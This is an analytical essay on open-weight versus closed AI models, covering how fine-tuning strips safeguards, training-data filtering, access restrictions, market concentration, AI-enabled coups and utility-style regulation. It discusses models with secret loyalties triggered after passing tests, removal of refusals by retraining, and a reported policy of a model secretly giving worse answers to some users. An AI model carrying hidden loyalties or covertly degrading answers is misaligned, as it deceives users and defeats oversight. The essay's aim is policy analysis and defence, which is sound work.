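A safeguard for an open-weight model has to work when users try to remove it. Filters around the model can't stop such users, who can leave the filters out. Extra safety post-training, like the training Meta gave Muse Spark Open, stays in the weights, but further fine-tuning can undo it. Tests of the published version therefore show only how the model behaves before anyone modifies it, so they don't cover the most determined attackers.

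Filtering the training data has worked better, at least for biology. In O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

For models as small as these, however, training on 300 million tokens takes only about nine hours on one data-centre chip. A well-funded group could train for much longer if it could collect enough suitable text. An agent might also find the missing information by searching. Filtering is a useful and inexpensive obstacle, but it doesn't prove that a much larger model is safe to publish.

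Filtering is much less promising for cyber security. Lambert suspects that most hacking skill comes from extremely good programming, which developers can teach using public code. If so, a model trained without texts about hacking could still hack well, unless its developer also removed the programming ability that customers want. CFG describes two other methods as being at an early stage: making weights resist tampering, and "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge after training.

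### Whether it helps to restrict only the most capable models

If open-weight models match a closed model within months, restricting access to the closed model can only delay misuse, and the value of the delay depends on how much defenders do in the meantime. Suppose attackers get a similar open model after five months. If partners with early access to the closed model fix 15% of their remaining security flaws each month, 44% of the flaws will be left by then. If they fix only 3% a month, 86% will be left, and the restriction will have achieved little.

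The benefit of a programme like Glasswing therefore depends on who its partners are and how quickly they work. A hospital supplier without access can't use the model to fix its software in the months before public release, and then faces the same attackers as everyone else. Extending trusted access to more defenders could do more good than delaying the public release by another month. It also increases the chance of a leak, but the developer can close a leaked account.

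Keeping a model private also prevents distillation, but in *Open models recap* Lambert doubts that this would gain much time. Developers use a stronger model's answers mainly as examples early in post-training, while the most important skills now come from reinforcement learning. That can involve 20 to 40 million attempts at tasks, and paying a frontier model to mark them all would cost $20 million to $40 million even at $1 each.

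Restrictions also become less useful once an open model catches up. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, tighter limits on Mythos 5 would do little to stop hackers and could leave more defenders in Hugging Face's position. Anthropic's November pause makes more sense because it applies to new models that are more capable than anything people can download. The company should review its restrictions each time a strong open-weight model appears and loosen those that no longer protect anyone.

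Biological misuse is different because the defences against it, such as vaccines, better screening of DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment, take longer to put in place than software patches, and longer than the few months before open models catch up. A temporary restriction on the best closed model therefore gives less protection against biological misuse than against hacking. It matters more that developers of later open models filter their training data and test the models for any remaining dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights.

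## Whether many smaller models spread power

A developer that restricts a dangerous model also decides who else may use it. Supporters of open weights worry that such decisions give a few companies too much power, and hope that specialised and personal models will spread that power more widely. Microsoft (2026) and the companies that signed its letter on open weights argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

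### Three kinds of concentration

*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) separates three meanings of the term: few organisations develop the best models, few organisations provide them as services, or few people decide what the models do. Each can vary without the others. In the table, each of the other rows differs from the ChatGPT row in only one respect.

| Example | Development | Provision | Control over tasks |
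|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, where users choose what to ask | Concentrated | Concentrated | Spread |
| Muse Spark Open, which any company can host | Concentrated | Spread | Spread |
| Many developers' models, all sold through one cloud company (invented) | Spread | Concentrated | Spread |
| A government takes over the leading developer and gives all the orders (invented) | Concentrated | Concentrated | Concentrated |

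In the comments on *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated*, a reader objected that the three kinds of concentration are linked, because whoever has the hardware can cut off everyone else. Barnett replied that Amazon could also cut off the customers who rent its servers, but it lets them run what they like because it needs the income. He added that contracts and laws could protect AI users, much as they stop a bank from taking its customers' money. He conceded that control might be more concentrated than it looked, since a government can always pass a law to nationalise AI.

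The June 2026 export control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can take control without nationalising anything. It was, by several accounts, the first such order on specific AI models (The Next Web, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The order barred only foreign nationals, but these included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company withdrew both models from everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

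Barnett's account fits ordinary times, when Fable's customers decided what it did, but his critic was right about emergencies. A description of control therefore needs to cover who directs a model day to day and who can stop it.

Barnett also thinks spreading control makes it less likely that all powerful AIs will act together towards one harmful goal. That follows only if users' instructions determine what the models do. If a billion people each direct a copy of the same model, and that model has a hidden fault, all the copies may misbehave in the same way. Protecting against this risk requires several independent developers as well as many users.

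Market shares are a poor guide to how power is spread, partly because they don't show who could cut off a customer's access to a model. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, looks at turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and finds it hard to get comparable data covering the whole market. Shares also depend on what is measured. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, cites an analysis of OpenRouter in which closed models had about 80% of usage but 96% of revenue, at six times the price of open models.

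### The case that smaller models spread power

Ramakrishnan, who runs an AI insurance business, makes a careful case for open weights. He argues that they spread the operation of models but not their development, and that a customer who holds a copy has a right to leave the developer. To conclude that specialised and personal models also spread power, the argument needs three premises:

1. The models are good enough for the tasks that confer power.
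2. Nobody can cut off their owners.
3. Their owners do not depend on a few suppliers.

Open models are good enough for much business work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. At any one time, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the best closed model succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks, the best open model succeeds at half of all 7-hour tasks. This gap would make little difference to an insurer whose claims take an hour each.

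In a contest, though, power comes from being better than the other side. If two trading firms look for the same mispriced share, the firm whose model finds it first makes the profit, and the other gets nothing, even if its model is nearly as good. Armies that search for flaws in each other's networks are in the same position.

Unreleased models widen the gap between closed and open models. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic had Mythos for 114 days before it released Fable. Adding those days to Mozilla's figure for the gap raises it to about eight months. Mozilla finds that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with an eight-month lead, the developer's own staff would have a model that could do tasks nearly three times as long as the best open model can.

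This ratio could grow even if the lag did not. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns that AI research done by AI could give one group a decisive lead. If such research cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stayed at eight months, the ratio would be 256. Followers might also speed up and shorten the lag. Still, an open model a few months behind the frontier may be a much weaker counterweight if progress is faster than it is today.

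Nobody can cut a company off from its own copy of a model's weights, but Ramakrishnan lists other things the company might still depend on, including restricted chips, outside security updates and the terms of a licence. A company that rents its servers also needs its cloud provider's consent to run the model.

Many organisations can't yet make good use of the right to leave a model provider. Ramakrishnan cites a survey of 1,410 developers in which 51% of teams using open models got them into production, compared with 63% of teams using closed ones. The gap was wider at larger companies (57% compared with 73%). People who run Muse Glimmer on a laptop are harder to cut off than these companies, but their model is much weaker.

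The premise about suppliers is the hardest to defend. Owners need chips, and the number of copies they can run matters as much as the quality of the model. A laptop might run one agent, while a company with 100,000 data-centre chips, each running ten agents, could have a million copies of the same model. *Extreme power concentration* points out that AI at scale still depends on Nvidia to design the chips, TSMC to manufacture them, ASML to supply the manufacturing machines, and a few large cloud companies.

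Gahntz expects chip and computing providers to win in all four of his possible futures. In the one he calls "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to make them. Catalini, in an essay for the newsletter Forward Future, is less worried about chips in the long run. He argues that physical bottlenecks are visible and that high prices attract investment in new capacity. But he accepts that scarcity may increase concentration until that capacity arrives.

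Owners also need new base models. A model downloaded today will keep working, but if the rate Mozilla measured holds, the best closed model in a year will handle tasks about 4.5 times as long as today's best. Only a few companies can afford to train replacements, and they publish the weights for strategic reasons. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight models as a way to stop closed laboratories from taking money that would otherwise go into chips. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from Muse Spark Open.

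Companies can quickly change their policies on publishing model weights. In spring 2026 Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, warned that Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its newest models and that Alibaba was offering more of its models only through an API. Meta was publishing weights again within months. A Letter a Day counts five independent Chinese laboratories and France's Mistral among the other suppliers of open weights. Having several suppliers protects users if one company changes its policy, but a single order from the Chinese government could stop five of these six from publishing weights.

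Even if all three premises held, power might spread among companies without reaching most people. *Extreme power concentration* argues that if AI replaces workers, income will move from wages to the owners of capital, whichever companies win. Wages are now about 55% of GDP. A thousand small firms could each replace their staff with their own models, and those workers would lose their bargaining power just as they would if one giant firm had replaced them.

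### When a supplier becomes a competitor

Open weights have a clearer benefit for companies that fear their own suppliers. In his Herald Business column, Catalini recalls that in 2017 Walmart told some technology suppliers to keep their work off Amazon's cloud service, AWS, if they wanted Walmart's business. Walmart objected because every dollar spent on AWS strengthened a company that was trying to take over retailing, not because of any problem with the service. Netflix could accept relying on AWS because it competed with only one of Amazon's businesses.

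Catalini thinks the leading AI laboratories are now, like Amazon, in a position to compete with their own customers. They began by selling access to models, but increasingly sell finished agents for law, finance, design and medicine. A law firm that pays for such a laboratory's model is therefore funding a possible competitor. The firm also becomes more dependent on the laboratory as it builds its experts' unwritten judgement into a system that works only with that model.

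The laboratories have responded by promising not to keep customer data or train on it. According to Catalini, this settles who stores the data but not who controls the service, and a supplier that keeps its promise can still launch a product that competes with the customer's. He says the laboratories have yet to commit credibly to remaining suppliers. They could do so by letting customers own specialised models and selling them access to the frontier model as a teacher for those models.

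An open-weight model gives the customer an alternative to its current supplier, but switching still costs money. Ramakrishnan would measure that cost in engineer-weeks. Suppose an insurer could get equally good results from an open model at the same running cost. If switching takes 40 engineer-weeks at $5,000 each, the insurer can avoid a price rise for $200,000. If it takes 800, switching costs $4 million, and the supplier can charge much more before the insurer leaves.

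Consumers seem to face much less lock-in. In *Competition in Generative AI* (2026), Egan, Russel and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million Americans and found that the major AI services kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Switching rose around major model releases. But nearly all these customers paid $30 or less a month, and probably few had built a business around the service. *Contested Ground* (2025), an economic consultancy's paper, reports that businesses use several providers at once, probably to avoid lock-in, though Demirer and colleagues found that most such firms did over 90% of their work with one model.

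Catalini's Forward Future essay gives an example of a customer leaving its supplier. In the 1870s an affiliate of the Pennsylvania Railroad expanded into oil refining, which brought it into competition with Standard Oil, the railway's main oil customer. John D. Rockefeller, who ran Standard Oil, moved its freight to other railways. The Pennsylvania fought a ruinous price war and lost more money in a strike, and Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Catalini compares AI laboratories to the railways, and companies with valuable work to send elsewhere to Standard Oil.

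The example is good evidence that being able to leave gives a customer power, but poor evidence that it spreads power widely. Rockefeller won because his company was big enough to hurt a railway. Within months Standard Oil was collecting 20 cents a barrel from the Pennsylvania Railroad, even on oil the railway carried for Standard's rivals. Wheeler (2026) also draws on the railways in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, but to warn that a crash could let the dominant AI firms absorb their competitors.

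### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. Until now a coup has needed many helpers, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If each person involved has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret less than 1% of the time with 100 people and 77% of the time with five.

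Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. One is exclusive access, where leaders of an AI company or a government could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. Good open-weight models would weaken this advantage considerably, because courts, newspapers, opposition parties and other companies could use them to detect a plot and defend themselves. This works only while open-weight models are fairly close in capability to the strongest ones. Exclusive access can also arise through ordinary policy. Bove reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to just over 100 selected American companies and federal agencies shortly before the company restored general access in July.

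Another route is secret loyalty. Someone at a developer could train a model that passes every test but later serves that person, for instance after an army has installed it in its robots. Publishing the weights lets more people look for the loyalty, but they could easily miss it if it needs an unknown trigger, as in the insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues. Companies that build specialised models on the same base might also carry the loyalty into many of them. Independent base models offer better protection. If an army buys from three unrelated developers, a plotter has to corrupt all three or settle for controlling a third of the army's systems.

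The remaining route is to replace staff with AI. A president or general could swap soldiers and officials for systems that obey only one person, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Models owned by businesses and private citizens would do little to prevent this, and open weights might make it easier. Bove recalls that the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Unlike the supplier of a hosted model, the developer of an open-weight model can't refuse in this way, because the army already has the weights and can train away the model's own refusals.

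These scenarios assume AI that can obediently do most of the work of soldiers, officials and strategists. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely they are, but several of the proposed defences would be useful regardless. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to share frontier models with several parties, which spreads access without publishing the weights. *Extreme power concentration* suggests requiring several people to authorise any serious action by an AI system, and training models to follow the law as well as their operator.

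### The safety case for fewer developers

Spreading AI more widely makes coups harder but may make accidents and misuse more likely. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition can push developers to neglect safety research and release models too soon. A developer with more of the market also bears more of the cost of an accident. In a hypothetical example, an accident at any developer would cost the whole industry $10 billion in lost customers and stricter rules, and a $20 million precaution would reduce the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth $100 million to a single developer that owns the whole industry but only $10 million to each of ten equal developers, so the single developer would pay for the precaution and none of the ten would do so alone.

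Developers leave harm to people outside the industry out of this calculation unless courts make them pay for it. Even a monopolist left to itself would therefore spend too little on safety.

Wider access creates more opportunities for misuse. If each holder of a dangerous model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 0.1% with 1,000 holders and 63% with a million. This calculation leaves out the holders who would use the model for defence. In his Forward Future essay, Catalini says it is already clear that open models help defenders more than attackers in cyber security. That seems too confident, given the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November. Catalini accepts that biology may be different, and suggests controlling the equipment and materials needed to carry out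 a design. Such controls would work whichever model someone had used.

Concentration can also speed up dangerous work. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few companies with monopoly profits can pay for more powerful models than many companies with thin margins can, and that the few also have more money to influence regulators and more reason to do so. The frontier market of 2026 may have the disadvantages of both competition and concentration, since it has enough companies for a race and few enough that they can lobby together.

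### Regulating frontier developers like utilities

Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers, and regulators to treat the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. They don't try to pick the right number of developers. They suggest several measures, all of which have difficulties.

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
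| Licence | A developer can operate only while it meets rules on safety, price and service | It may keep newcomers out |
| Price or revenue cap | A regulator sets a limit based on costs or a fair return | Costs are hard to observe and change quickly |
| Reliability | Developers must keep outages rare and announce them | A dangerous model may need to go offline at once |
| Equal treatment | Similar customers get the same access at the same price | Developers need some freedom to refuse risky customers |
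| Interoperability | Customers can move between models, as Open Banking lets them move between banks | Software built around one model's habits may work badly with another |
| Safety spending | Developers must invest in safety research in proportion to the risk, as banks must hold capital | Spending is easier to measure than results |

Price caps look like the least urgent of these, since competition has already cut prices sharply. Equal treatment would do more to address the problem Catalini describes, because it could stop a laboratory from giving its own legal agent a better model than it sells to law firms, or giving it new models sooner. If lighter measures failed, Vipra and Korinek would consider breaking companies up by function, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T.

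Under a hypothetical rule setting safety spending at 5% of revenue, Anthropic would have had to spend $850 million on safety research in the third quarter of 2026. Regulators would have to decide what counted as safety research, because much of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it sell better.

Utility-style rules offer little protection against a coup from within the government. A licence that officials can revoke also gives them a way to punish a developer for refusing to help them. If governments adopt licences, a court or an independent regulator should therefore hold the power to revoke them, not the officials who buy the models.

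### A public alternative at the frontier

Regulation would still leave private companies to decide who can do research on the best models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski called for a well-funded research commons that would let scientists work near the frontier without joining a closed laboratory. It would need frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, leading researchers and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it.

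Konwinski's example of the problem is an Anthropic policy under which the model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to decide. He also thinks openness is good for safety, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge the experts.

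Konwinski compares the commons to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy and improve, whereas a new frontier model, by his own account, costs billions of dollars. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about Linux, the open-source operating system, which thousands of programmers could improve by each fixing a part. Programmers can't repair a file of model weights piece by piece in this way, so a commons would have to pay for whole training runs.

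Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He hopes that having fewer resources would lead its researchers to methods the laboratories overlook. That may happen, but a commons that stayed behind the frontier would be a limited check on a company or government with exclusive access to a better model. It would also have to compete with everyone else for scarce chips, and it would need the cooperation of closed laboratories to study their models.

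The commons would face the same choices about dangerous models as any developer. Publishing everything would add to the risk of misuse, but holding anything back would make its managers gatekeepers who decide who can see what. They could at least follow published rules and answer to more than one funder.

A more modest version already exists. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A larger effort could release a new, thoroughly tested base model every year, some months behind the frontier. Companies and individuals with their own models would then have a supplier that did not depend on Meta's or Nvidia's business strategy.
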